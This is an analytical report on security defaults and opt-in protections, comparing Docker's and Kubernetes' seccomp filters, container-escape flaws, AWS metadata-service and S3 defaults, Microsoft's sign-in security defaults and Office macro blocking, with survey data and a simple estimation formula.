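Docker released version 29.4.2 on 1 May, two days after the disclosure, with a filter that blocked AF_ALG in the ordinary socket call. The filter could not do the same for the older call, socketcall, because that call keeps the socket's type in memory, where the filter cannot read it. Even ordinary 64-bit programs can use socketcall, so Docker blocked it entirely, assuming that only very old programs still needed it.

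The assumption was wrong. Docker found that 32-bit programs always use the older call if they are written in Go or built with older versions of the standard C library. SteamCMD, a tool for running game servers, lost its network connection, and so did some programs running under Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux.

Users whose programs broke had a reason to remove the filter. Docker told them in the release notes not to, and offered a slightly looser profile that allowed socketcall again. An attacker in a container using this profile could still exploit Copy Fail, so Docker advised it only for containers that needed it, on hosts with a patched kernel. It is unknown how many users followed this advice and how many disabled the filter with `unconfined`.

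Version 29.4.3, released on 6 May, moved the main block to AppArmor and SELinux. These check the request when the kernel creates the socket and its type is known, whichever call the program used. The filter again allowed socketcall and kept checking the ordinary call as a second layer.

Debian and Ubuntu, which use AppArmor, got the new protection with the update. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, it works only if the administrator has turned on Docker's SELinux option, which is off by default. On hosts with neither mechanism, the older call stayed open. The same release also fixed a bug that had kept updated AppArmor profiles from taking effect until the machine rebooted, so some earlier improvements to the default may have reached users much later than Docker intended.

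Docker concludes that a single update to its engine protects every container on the host and is often the fastest remedy available. For several days it was the only remedy for many users, because their distributions had not released a repaired kernel. Help Net Security reported the day after the disclosure that many distributions had already released one, but according to Docker, Ubuntu still had not by 27 May. Operators who had never heard of AF_ALG got the block by updating and restarting Docker. With an opt-in filter, each of them would have had to learn of the flaw and write the rule.

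I think this is the best argument for a shared default, better than any of the percentages. But the update doesn't protect hosts whose owners don't install it, and it may not protect containers whose users have replaced the default profiles with their own.

Copy Fail also exposed weaknesses in older rules. The ban on sockets to virtual machines had the same gap until September 2026, when Docker closed it in version 29.8.0 with AppArmor and SELinux rules. Version 29.10.0 then blocked obsolete kinds of socket in both the filter and the AppArmor profile, reviving the idea behind Cormack's withdrawn change. But the filter's list of allowed calls hardly shrank. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandboxing software, counted 361 calls that any container could make unconditionally under Docker 29.5.2, released two weeks after the Copy Fail fix.

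Docker's filter blocked the io_uring calls when they were new. This cautious default worked until Docker's developers, under pressure to support new software, opened a gap by adding the calls to the list of allowed calls. Docker now blocks them again.

### Flaws that no profile covers

In September 2026 the security firm DepthFirst published an exploit for a flaw (CVE-2026-80521) in Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. An attacker inside a container can use the flaw to gain root on the host. The default filters of both Docker and Kubernetes allow these sockets, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). Blocking AF_ALG inconvenienced few people, but blocking Unix sockets in a general-purpose default would break a great deal of ordinary software. The kernel developers had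 fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu had still not shipped the fix when the exploit appeared. At that point nobody had confirmed any real attacks.

DepthFirst concludes that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary and run each untrusted program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The firm found the flaw with an AI model trained to find vulnerabilities, and it has an interest in saying that such discoveries are now easy. But The Hacker News counts this flaw as the latest in a series, after Copy Fail in April and a July flaw in futex, the call that threads use to wait for each other. AI tools also helped with the research behind those two. All three flaws were in parts of the kernel that default containers could reach.

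This affects how much we can rely on a test from 2017. If a filter blocks rarely used system calls, attackers trying to escape a container will look for bugs in the common ones, and *b* will fall over time even if the profile doesn't change. I don't think anyone knows the current value of *b*.

Some flaws are in Docker itself or in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers. A profile restricts the process inside the container but not the software outside that sets the container up, which often runs as root. In November 2025 Docker fixed three high-severity flaws in runc that each allowed a full breakout by bypassing runc's limits on writing to sensitive kernel files.

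In May 2026 Docker fixed a flaw in its command for copying files in and out of containers. A malicious container could plant a program that the command then ran with root privileges on the host. The attack worked with all of Docker's defaults in place and only required the operator to copy a file.

One flaw, which Docker fixed in June 2026, let a specially crafted build request switch off the system-call filter and AppArmor without the user's permission. It affected the containers in which Docker builds images. The limits on Linux capabilities still applied.

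## Kubernetes left the filter off, and what operators then configured

Docker treated it as a flaw that a build request could switch off its filter. A container moved from Docker to Kubernetes also lost the filter, but this was by design.

### One container under Docker and under Kubernetes

An operator can run the web server nginx in Docker with one command, and the filter applies. In Kubernetes, the operator writes a manifest, a text file that describes the pod to run. A pod is a group of one or more containers that share storage and network resources. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a node, one of the machines in the cluster. There, an agent called the kubelet has a container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, start the containers.

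Both runtimes have their own default filter, but nginx starts without one if the manifest names no profile. Datadog Security Labs' *What's new for security in Kubernetes 1.27* (2023) dates this difference from Docker to 2016, early in the Kubernetes project.

The other layers mostly stay in place. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Linux capabilities in Kubernetes projects, points out that Kubernetes has no default set of capabilities, so containers get the runtime's set. nginx therefore still cannot change the machine's clock. But it can normally create a user namespace, which only the filter prevents in a default Docker container.

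A manifest's author can turn the filter back on in the security context, a node's owner can do it with a kubelet setting, and whoever configures the runtime can set a profile for containers that don't specify one. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), the design document for filtering by default, describes the runtime option for both containerd and CRI-O. Within a manifest, a container's own setting overrides the pod's. If a node has the kubelet setting on, and one of its pods has an nginx container marked Unconfined and a Redis container with no setting, Redis runs with the filter and nginx runs without it.

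This makes it hard to find out whether a container has a filter. The Kubernetes project warned in a 2021 blog post, *Enable seccomp for all workloads with a new v1.22 alpha feature*, that the usual command-line tool would not show the profile if the manifest had left the field empty. The operator then has to check the kubelet's configuration or inspect the running container on its node.

### The proposal of 2017

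Kubernetes at first let developers request a filter through an annotation, a note attached to a pod. In May 2017 Frazelle, who had added the filter to Docker, proposed applying one by default. Her proposal, *seccomp: add default profile*, would have given Kubernetes a profile much like Docker's.

Nobody in the discussion opposed the idea. One reviewer asked how the project could change the profile later without breaking people's software, and thought that upgrading a node should not replace the profile automatically. Frazelle answered that the profile should not need major changes once deployed. This now looks optimistic, since Docker blocked socketcall in 2026 and broke many 32-bit programs, and the block lasted only one release.

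Another reviewer, Paul Weil, pointed out that any profile would be a change for nearly all users. Frazelle replied that, despite all her testing before Docker's release, she had been surprised when nobody's software broke. She didn't claim that the same would happen with Kubernetes. Weil was satisfied as long as users could add an annotation to go back to running unconfined.

The proposal then grew. A reviewer wanted a specification of the profile format first, so Frazelle wrote one, which raised the question of who in a cluster should be allowed to define profiles. Other reviewers suggested splitting up the work, and one asked whether she would have time to finish it for version 1.10. In March 2018 she said she still needed to find the time. An automated program then labelled the proposal stale, and later rotten, and posted a notice that rotten proposals close after 30 more days without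 activity.

The default seems to have failed at this stage because one developer was short of time. A small code change had been enough for Docker, but in Kubernetes the same idea had turned into the design of a new programming interface.

### A switch for the owner of each node

Kubernetes made its seccomp support stable in version 1.19 and moved the setting from the annotation into the security context. Besides Unconfined and RuntimeDefault, the new field accepts the value Localhost, which applies a profile file stored on the node. If that file is missing, the container does not start, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. An empty field, however, still meant no filter. The 2021 blog post acknowledges that nothing had changed "from an overall security perspective". It accepts this for compatibility with older releases, but adds that the project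 should fix it in the long term.

The project began work on *KEP-2413* in February 2021. Its summary describes enabling seccomp by default for all workloads, but its stated goal is only to "provide a way" of doing so, and the new feature met only that narrower goal.

Kubernetes introduces features behind switches called feature gates. In version 1.22, where this feature was in alpha, a node's owner had to turn on both the gate and a separate kubelet setting, and the kubelet would not start with only one of them on. In version 1.25, the beta, the gate was on by default but the kubelet setting stayed off. In version 1.27, the feature became stable and the gate could no longer be turned off. According to the design document, if a cluster's owner did nothing, "No default profile will be applied unless configured."

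Even after the SeccompDefault feature became stable and permanently available, Kubernetes still ran containers without a filter by default. An administrator who saw only the feature's name and release status could easily have thought the filter was on. The documentation for version 1.36, nine releases later, gives no sign that the default has changed.

The feature did change who has to act. Datadog Security Labs describes the earlier method, in which developers turned the filter on for each container, as laborious and time-consuming. To require it across a whole cluster, administrators needed additional software that checks every pod before it starts. Now the owner of a node can turn the filter on by default for everything on it. The filter is still opt-in for the owner, but it is then opt-out for developers, who can still write Unconfined in a manifest. Because this is much less work than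 configuring each container, the share of deployments with a filter should have risen after version 1.27, though none of the surveys discussed below measured it.

### Breakage and speed

The main reason for caution was that programs that had always run without a filter might fail with one. According to the design document, a failure would appear when Kubernetes next scheduled a workload on a node with the feature enabled. A program could therefore run for months on one machine and fail when Kubernetes moved it to another. Reversing the change required restarting the workloads.

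The Kubernetes project advises administrators to test every workload in a separate environment before enabling the setting node by node. They can check the code for system calls that the default profile would block, run the program's tests and search the logs for blocked calls, or use a version of the profile that logs forbidden calls but allows them. This is sound advice, but one developer had already done this testing for all Docker users. Kubernetes left it to each administrator, and those who skip it have no filter.

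In fairness to the Kubernetes maintainers, Frazelle could test only what people had published. Companies run private software on Kubernetes, often in production, and outsiders cannot test it in advance. A production outage also does more harm than a failed container on a developer's laptop.

Performance was a smaller concern. The design document describes the overhead of checking each system call as very low. On some older kernels, however, giving a process a seccomp filter also turned on protections against Spectre, a family of processor flaws, and the slowdown came largely from those protections. Before the feature could become stable, the maintainers required documentation of the slowdown and its workarounds, which included updating the kernel or turning off its Spectre protections.

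The maintainers also considered writing their own profile, which would have been easier to document and would have let them improve the filter without depending on several runtimes. They preferred RuntimeDefault because the runtimes already had profiles and Kubernetes would not have to ship another. As a result, the same manifest can get somewhat different filters under containerd and CRI-O, or under two versions of either.

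### Whether Docker's filter covered most containers

Docker's filter has been on by default since 2016. The exploit tests and surveys in this report do not show whether it has protected most containers since then, because none of them counted containers by the software that started them.

They do contain evidence that makes the claim doubtful for production systems. *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, by Rahman, Shamim and colleagues, cites an industry survey in which 91% of 500 practitioners used Kubernetes to manage containers. It also cites a 77% market share for Kubernetes among such tools in September 2020. Neither figure measures the number of containers, but large operators run a great many of them. PayPal has 200,000, according to the same paper. A few companies of that size could run more containers than all the developers who use Docker on a laptop.

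A survey of which companies use Docker would not settle the question either. Many clusters used Docker as their container runtime until Kubernetes dropped its built-in support in version 1.24, but a pod without a profile still ran unconfined in those clusters because the kubelet turned off Docker's filter. Docker's default protected containers that people started with Docker directly. The share of all containers started that way is unknown, so saying it was most of them is a guess.

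### What projects wrote in their manifests

The Kubernetes default would have made little difference if operators had switched the filter on themselves. The best available evidence on what they configured comes from public manifests.

Liu and colleagues combined two earlier collections of open-source Kubernetes projects with one of their own. For the new collection, they searched GitHub for projects that use Helm, a tool for packaging Kubernetes manifests, and left out those with fewer than 20 stars. The combined set had 192 projects, 150 of which had manifests that configure containers. A project counted as using a setting if at least one of its manifests did.

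Eighty of the 150 projects (53.33%) set a security context somewhere. Thirty-eight (25.33%) set Linux capabilities, and 29 (19.33%) dropped all of them for at least one container, the starting point that security guides usually recommend. The other 70 projects left every security setting in this part of the file untouched.

The study did not count seccomp use, so it gives no direct figure for *a*, the share of deployments that would turn the filter on. At most 53% of projects can have requested the filter through the current field, because the rest had no security context. A few older projects may still have used the annotation, which is outside the security context. The true figure is probably a good deal lower than 53%, because many projects use a security context only to choose the user account a program runs under.

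The same numbers are also weak evidence about *r*, retention. The runtime's reduced set of Linux capabilities is an opt-out protection in Kubernetes, as it is in Docker. Of the 150 projects, 112 never mention capabilities, so they keep the reduced set, except where they use privileged containers, which this count does not cover. Most of the others have at least one container with fewer capabilities than the default. Most projects therefore kept the default protection, but most did not use the option to strengthen it.

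Rahman and colleagues' results seem much better, but they include many manifests that do not describe containers, such as those that configure network routing or store passwords. The researchers downloaded 92 repositories in November 2021, containing 2,039 manifests, and wrote a program to search them for 11 kinds of insecure setting. It reported 83 cases of a missing security context, in fewer than 5% of the manifests. When Liu and colleagues examined 52 container projects from the same collection, 33 had no security context in any file. The count by project is more useful for estimating *a*, although it treats a project as a success even if only one of its manifests sets a security context.

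Both counts have a bias that is hard to correct. Public manifests are often starting points that a company may tighten before use. A company may also turn the filter on for its nodes, which no manifest would show. But projects with many stars and active contributors probably get more scrutiny than the average company's internal files.

Anybody who searched for Kubernetes security practices in 2020 would quickly have learned that pods needed settings of their own. *XI Commandments of Kubernetes Security* (Shamim, Bhuiyan and Rahman, 2020) collected 104 blog posts, talks and videos by practitioners, 81 of which recommended security policies for pods, networks or the cluster generally. The pod policies included setting a security context and enabling Linux security modules. The paper does not report how many sources mentioned system-call filters.

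Projects also did not reliably correct their settings as they matured. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) compared 73 Helm packages at an early "incubator" stage and after promotion to "stable". Some operational problems became less common, but critical security misconfigurations often persisted or came back. Rahman and colleagues found no relation between the age of a manifest and whether it contained an insecure setting, though longer manifests were more likely to contain one.

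Three of the four existing scanners that Rahman and colleagues compared with their own had no check for a missing security context. Opt-in protections also depend on people knowing about them, and even specialists may not know them all. Two of the researchers, both experienced with Kubernetes, sorted the same manifests into types of insecure setting. One found 11 types. The other found six because they did not know that the remaining settings existed.

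### Containers that need privilege

An operator leaves the filter off by doing nothing, but has to deliberately add a line to the manifest to run a privileged container. Rahman and colleagues found ten cases of this in the 2,039 manifests. Nine came from the 21 GitLab repositories and one from the 71 GitHub repositories, so a few projects could account for nearly all of them.

Some software needs unusual privileges. The paper's examples of privileged containers include a server that shares files over a network and a storage service for virtual machines. Such programs may have to mount file systems, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Programs that set up a node's networking or monitor its kernel may also need extra privileges. These workloads can't run under the default profile, so counting them as carelessly configured would exaggerate the problem. They are still attractive targets, because an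 attacker who takes one over is close to controlling the machine.

However, needing one privilege does not justify granting all of them. A container that mounts a file system, for example, does not need access to every device on the host. Ordinary web applications and databases usually need no extra privileges. If one runs as a privileged container, the most likely explanation is that someone was trying to get past a permission error.

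Liu and colleagues' tool works out which Linux capabilities a program needs by following its code from the starting point to the system calls it can reach and identifying the capabilities those calls require. In ten Kubernetes projects written in Go, it removed 55% of the capabilities on average. The sample is small and covers only one language, and a tool that reads code can miss calls that happen only in unusual circumstances. But the result suggests that even the reduced default set grants more capabilities than much of this software needs.

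Public files cannot show how many containers actually run privileged or as root. Companies that sell monitoring and security software, such as Datadog, Sysdig and Wiz, are best placed to count them because their customers install their programs alongside the containers. The companies' figures would need some care, since they gain when the problem looks large, and their customers differ from other operators in having already bought such a product. A useful count would list system software separately. Every node in a cluster typically runs its own copies of the networking and monitoring agents, so a few programs with a legitimate need for privilege can produce many privileged containers.

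### The opt-in rate in the formula

The invented example of 1,000 deployments assumed that 10% of operators would turn the filter on. The percentages from Liu and colleagues can replace this value of *a*. The other assumptions stay the same, so an opt-out filter still stops 360 attacks, and the default's contribution is 360 minus the number an opt-in filter would stop.

| Behaviour used as a stand-in for turning on the filter | *a* | Attacks an opt-in filter stops | The default's own contribution |
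|---|---|---|---|
| Setting any security context | 53% | 213 | 147 |
| Setting Linux capabilities | 25% | 101 | 259 |
| Dropping all Linux capabilities | 19% | 77 | 283 |

The default adds some protection in every row, and in the lower two it adds more than twice what voluntary use of the filter achieves. The values of *r* and *b* are still invented, so the numbers of attacks mean nothing by themselves. The comparison between *r* and *a* is more robust. Even in the top row, which almost certainly overstates how many projects ask for the filter, nearly half of Docker's users would have to remove their filter before the default stopped making a difference. Docker's developers would probably have heard about it if that many users had done so.

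The table could mislead in two ways. First, it counts projects rather than deployments. If the 29 projects that drop all capabilities are also the most widely installed, the share of running containers with tight settings could be much higher than 19%. Second, dropping all capabilities takes more care than requesting the default filter, because the developer must find out which ones to add back. RuntimeDefault is a single line and, if Docker's experience is a guide, breaks few programs, so some people who would never drop all capabilities might still request the filter. A direct count of manifests with a seccomp setting would remove most of this uncertainty, and the three collections already contain the necessary files.

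### Distributions and policies that are stricter

Many organisations get Kubernetes from a vendor that sets its own defaults and can turn the filter on for its customers, even though the project has not.

Red Hat does this in OpenShift. Since version 4.11, its standard policy for ordinary users applies the runtime's default filter to pods that do not name one, and it requires containers to run as a non-root user. Images built to run as root often fail there until somebody changes them or grants an exception. Red Hat loosened these settings for its Fragnesia test.

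Autopilot, a mode of Google's Kubernetes service in which Google manages the nodes, applies the runtime's default filter to pods that don't specify one. Customers can opt out of the filter, but Autopilot rejects privileged containers except for certain approved products.

These products make it harder to argue that a default filter is impractical in Kubernetes, but they do not show that the project could have added one without disruption. Customers of OpenShift or Autopilot have chosen a stricter product, often for new software, whereas a change in Kubernetes would affect people who were only installing an upgrade.

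Kubernetes offers the Pod Security Standards, three levels that a cluster can require pods to meet. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline forbids the best-known ways of gaining extra privileges, including privileged containers. Restricted also requires a container to run without root, drop all Linux capabilities (except, if needed, the one for binding to low-numbered ports) and name a seccomp profile.

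An administrator applies a level by labelling a namespace, which in Kubernetes is a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel's namespaces. Nothing is enforced without a label or a cluster-wide setting, so this is another opt-in control. The levels accept or reject pods but do not add missing settings. Baseline rejects a pod that sets its seccomp profile to Unconfined, but it accepts a pod with no seccomp setting, which on an ordinary node also runs without a filter.

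### A million exposed components

Most of the evidence so far concerns a protection that people did not switch on. *Uncovering Threats in Container Systems* (Choi, Seo and colleagues at KAIST, 2024) examines settings that are open by default. It uses data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which on 3 January 2023 listed about one million Docker and Kubernetes components that anyone online could reach. About three-quarters were API servers, which accept the commands that control a Kubernetes cluster, and most of the rest were kubelets.

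Choi and colleagues report that over 86% of these components ran with default configurations, citing ports and anonymous access as examples. The figure matches their count of Kubernetes servers that accept anonymous requests, which is allowed unless an administrator disables it. The ports are weaker evidence, because only 7.7% of the exposed API servers used 6443, which the paper gives as the usual port, while 89.3% used 443, the ordinary port for secure websites.

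This means that about 14% of the servers had anonymous access turned off, which is close to the 19% of projects that drop all Linux capabilities, though the two groups have little else in common. The sample contains only exposed servers, whose owners may be less careful than others. Some owners may not have chosen the setting themselves, because on a managed service the cloud company sets many of the API server's options.

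The exposure often comes from a default. Learnk8s, a training company, attributes most of it to the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all put the API server on the internet unless the customer chooses otherwise. The paper calls the components misconfigured, but many of their owners had probably left the default in place.

Docker's daemon accepts commands only from its own machine unless someone deliberately opens it to the network. The scan found 844 exposed Docker daemons and 744,612 exposed Kubernetes API servers. Part of the gap arises because people normally manage clusters remotely but rarely need to manage a single Docker machine that way. Still, a difference of nearly 900 to one fits the view that defaults have a strong effect.

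However, exposure alone does not mean a break-in. An API server treats an anonymous visitor as a user with a special name, and separate rules decide what that user may do. The *Accessible Kubernetes API Server Report* from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, says that a server that answers its probe is not necessarily open or vulnerable. Shadowserver's count was also lower, at 381,654 accessible systems according to TechRadar's *Nearly half a million Kubernetes servers left open to the Internet*. It includes only servers that reveal their version when asked.

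Choi and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do with such access. With permission, they scanned 150,235 addresses belonging to a research institute and found 57 exposed components. Three were vulnerable: one of the 42 kubelets, a Docker daemon and a store of Docker images. Four of the seven API servers accepted anonymous requests but revealed only which version they were running. The vulnerable kubelet disclosed far more, including the names and settings of its containers, one of which was privileged. The Docker daemon let the researchers run commands.

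Three out of 57 is about 5%, and the figures come from a single institute that undergoes regular security audits. So the insecure default was very common but did little direct harm in most of these cases.

The scan did find signs of real attacks. Of the exposed addresses, 1,071, or only about one in a thousand, appeared on public lists of addresses involved in spam, malware or other abuse. About two-thirds of those belonged to kubelets, which can let an attacker run commands inside containers. Being listed doesn't prove that an attacker got in through the exposed component, and because cloud companies reassign addresses, the abuse may have involved a different customer.

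More than half of the exposed API servers ran Kubernetes 1.21.14 or 1.22.15. Version 1.21.14 had no node-wide setting for the seccomp filter, and version 1.22.15 had it only as an alpha feature that operators had to turn on with two switches. A safer default in a new release would not have helped these clusters until their owners upgraded.

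## What happened when vendors changed a default

Vendors who change a default have the same trouble with old systems. Their changes are still better evidence than the comparison of Docker with Kubernetes, because most of the users are the same before and after.

Kubernetes decided not to change its default, so the useful cases come from cloud services, sign-in systems and office software. Vendors often publish how many customers have a protection but less often how many break-ins it prevented, and the two numbers can change quite differently.

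### A stricter metadata service at AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out virtual machines called instances. A program on an instance can get details about the machine from a metadata service, including temporary credentials for any other AWS services the instance is allowed to use. The metadata service has a fixed address that works only from inside the instance.

If a web application fetches a picture from any address a visitor types in, a visitor who types the metadata service's address may get the credentials instead. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* mentions several public reports of flaws involving the service, including two critical ones at the US Department of Defense.

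Version 2 of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a session token and send it with each later request. A tricked web application can usually fetch an address but cannot complete this exchange. Version 2 also guards against badly configured network equipment. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight*, it refuses token requests that carry a header typical of web proxies and sends the token in a packet that other network devices will not forward.

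AWS released version 2 of its EC2 Instance Metadata Service in November 2019 but left version 1 running beside it, so only owners who switched version 1 off got the full protection. AWS then changed the default in stages, according to its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). Amazon Linux 2023, an operating system released in March 2023, accepts only version 2 by default. AWS made the same change to quick launches from the web console that November. It also planned to make version 2 the default on new instance types from mid-2024, although customers could turn version 1 back on.

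AWS (2024) added an account setting that makes version 2 the default for all new instances, but the customer has to turn it on in each region. *IMDSv2 enforcement*, a blog post that welcomes this setting, points out that it "still leaves us with insecure defaults by default". None of these steps changed instances that were already running.

Datadog has measured the result among its customers:

| Instances that require version 2 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
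|---|---|---|---|
| All instances | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| Launched in the preceding weeks | not reported | 31% | 42% |
| More than a year old | not reported | 13% | 10% |

By 2025 the overall share had reached about half (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*), a large change after three years in which hardly anyone had opted in. However, AWS was also publishing migration guides and security companies were warning their customers about version 1, so the default does not explain all of the increase. Other suppliers changed their images too. SUSE, for example, applies the stricter setting to its new Linux releases (*Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access*).

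The yearly figures also come from different groups of customers. The 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* covers buyers of the company's security product and says they are probably more careful than average. The 2024 edition adds customers who bought Datadog's monitoring and logging products. This change may explain why the figure for old instances fell from 13% to 10%, and it suggests that the overall rise could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

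Fear of breaking software does not explain the slow start very well. In 2024, 70% of instances had used only version 2 for two weeks, but just 32% required it. Owners could therefore probably have switched off version 1 on roughly 38% of instances without affecting their programs, though two weeks may be too short to catch a job that runs once a month. Datadog also found that 22% of organisations required version 2 on none of their instances and 23% required it on all of them.

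These figures show that adoption rose, but none of them counts stolen credentials. The mechanism probably made some thefts harder, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Public access to stored files

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in buckets. New buckets were private from the start, but an owner could accidentally make one public with a badly written access rule. In 2018 Amazon added an opt-in setting that blocks public access even if a rule allows it. In April 2023 it began turning this setting on by default for every new bucket.

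Microsoft released a similar block for its cloud, Azure, in 2020 and turned it on for new storage accounts from November 2023. In the table, "bucket" also refers to Azure's equivalent.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets with public access blocked | 52% | 72% | 79% |
| S3 buckets open to the public | not reported | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure buckets with public access blocked | not reported | 21% | 42% |
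| Azure buckets open to the public | not reported | 5% | 2.6% |

On S3, the share of protected buckets rose by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the share of public ones barely moved. The block mostly covered buckets that were already private, though it may still have prevented future mistakes. Many of the remaining public buckets are probably older than the new default or public on purpose, such as those that hold images for websites.

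The jump from 52% to 72% is also hard to attribute to the default. It was measured between October 2022 and the autumn of 2023, and about half of that period came before AWS changed the default. Datadog credits wider awareness and well-publicised leaks as well as the new default. In 2025 Tafani-Dereeper described adoption as levelling off.

Azure's result looks better, since the share of public buckets nearly halved in the year Microsoft changed the default, but the new default may not have caused most of that fall. The 2023 report gives the protected share as both "two out of five" and 21%, which can't both be right. If two in five is correct, the protected share hardly changed in the following year, and something else must explain most of the fall in public buckets, possibly Datadog's wider sample in 2024.

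Datadog notes that public buckets do not necessarily hold sensitive data, and it did not count how many people lost data through them.

### Microsoft's security defaults

The sign-in cases come closer to measuring harm. Multifactor authentication adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to the password. Each organisation that uses Microsoft's cloud has its own section of the identity service, called a tenant, and its administrators decide whether to require the second proof.

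Microsoft (2023) reports that 0.7% of monthly active users in these tenants used multifactor authentication in 2017. The company made it free for everyone in 2018, and the share rose to only 1.8% over the next year, so price was evidently not the main obstacle. Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, puts the share of users who ever completed a multifactor check at about 9%, which he calls the most optimistic measurement.

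In October 2019 Microsoft began applying a package called security defaults to new tenants. It requires all users to register a second proof of identity for multifactor authentication, asks for that proof when a sign-in looks unusual, and blocks older programs that cannot ask for it. Administrators can turn the package off. By November 2023, 37% of users had multifactor authentication, and Microsoft attributed more than half of that use to security defaults.

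The pandemic makes the effect of security defaults much harder to isolate, because organisations whose staff suddenly worked from home had their own reasons to tighten sign-in. Microsoft acknowledges that the pandemic contributed to an earlier rise to 25%. But if security defaults account for over half of the 37%, they cover at least 18% of all users, about ten times the share that had opted in by 2019. Some of those users would have adopted the protection anyway, but probably not most.

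According to Microsoft, only a few hundred of more than 60,000 new tenants had opted out of the package by January 2020, mostly to use Conditional Access, a more flexible tool for writing sign-in rules. Microsoft later reported that more than 80% of new tenants kept the package.

Replacing the default with custom rules does not always improve security. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that its assessors often find users and administrators whom an organisation's own rules have missed. For example, a rule aimed at administrators does not apply to anyone whose administrator role covers only part of the organisation.

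Customers keep risky defaults too. Azure creates long-lived keys for its AI services automatically, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of the Azure organisations it studied had left this setting unchanged. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's comparable service, Bedrock, used its long-lived keys. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since an Azure key may exist without anyone using it, but an unused key can still be stolen and used.

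#### Compromised accounts

Microsoft says tenants with security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than tenants without them. This is one of the few published figures on harm, and it comes from internal data that outsiders cannot check.

The 80% figure also compares two different groups of tenants. The package blocks older sign-in programs, so tenants that depend on them tend to turn it off or never receive it. Those programs are a known weakness, and Microsoft's own data link disabling them to a 67% lower risk. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect differences between the tenants rather than the effect of the package. The figure could also understate that effect, because the package mostly protects small organisations without security staff, which Microsoft describes as often the most vulnerable.

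A separate study looked at individual accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues, in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, examined Microsoft's commercial accounts between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity to see which had really been compromised, and the researchers scaled the results up to the whole population. They estimated that 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication were compromised, compared with 0.0079% of those with it. The reduction in risk is

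1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%.

The researchers work for Microsoft, and they did not assign accounts to the two groups at random. Organisations that require multifactor authentication may be more careful in other ways. A second test removes part of this problem because it was limited to accounts whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. Among 7,861 such accounts, multifactor authentication stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1%.

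With these numbers, the default's contribution, (*r* − *a*) × *b*, can be estimated from real data for once. The cautious version takes *r* as 80%, *a* as 9% and *b* as 80%, and gives

(0.80 − 0.09) × 0.80 ≈ 57%.

The high estimate uses 94% for *r*, the retention rate in a later group of tenants, 1.8% for *a* and 99% for *b*, which gives about 91%. The default would therefore stop roughly 57% to 91% of account takeovers in the tenants that receive it. This range is crude because *r* is a share of tenants while *a* is a share of users, and neither value of *b* comes from an experiment. But *r* is so much larger than *a* that the default would matter even if *b* were half as large.

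#### Consumer accounts and enforcement

Microsoft had earlier enforced a similar rule on its consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox. From 2013 it gave people 60 days to add a second email address or phone number, then blocked sign-in until they did. Some teams inside the company feared that customers would leave. Microsoft says that account hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention rose by more than 5%. Retention may have risen partly because people who forgot their passwords could recover their accounts far more often if they had a second contact on file.

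In October 2024, Microsoft began requiring its business customers to use multifactor authentication on Azure's administration websites. Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025) reports that this first phase reached all tenants by March 2025. Unlike security defaults, which administrators could turn off, this requirement is mandatory.

Google saw a similar but smaller effect with consumer accounts. Its two-step verification was opt-in for a decade, and in 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than one in ten active accounts used it. During 2021 Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million existing accounts that already had suitable recovery details on file. In February 2022 it reported that compromises among those users had fallen by half. Google published no comparison group and did not say how many people later turned the feature off. Its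 50% is still a useful check on Microsoft's 80%, which compares two sets of organisations, because it measures a change in the same accounts.

### Where the attackers went

A default that blocks one kind of attack may just send attackers elsewhere. Microsoft's change to Office in 2022 is probably the best-documented example.

Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals had long emailed Word and Excel files whose macros installed malware. Office warned users about macros but showed a button that turned them on, so the attacker only had to persuade someone to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. The change started to reach users in April, though Microsoft withdrew it for a few weeks in July after complaints. Existing installations got the new default when they were updated, and administrators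 could still allow macros.

Proofpoint, an email-security company, found that the use of macro-enabled attachments in the attacks it saw fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks downloaded files so that Office can block their macros, but at the time the mark did not carry over to files inside a disk image. When Microsoft closed that gap in late 2022, some criminals switched to files for OneNote, its note-taking program.

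Attackers seem to have reacted partly to the announcement, since most of the period Proofpoint measured came before the block reached many users. Microsoft's earlier decision to disable an old type of Excel macro probably contributed too. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infected computers, so the net effect on victims is unknown. The new methods often required extra steps from the victim, which may have made them less successful.

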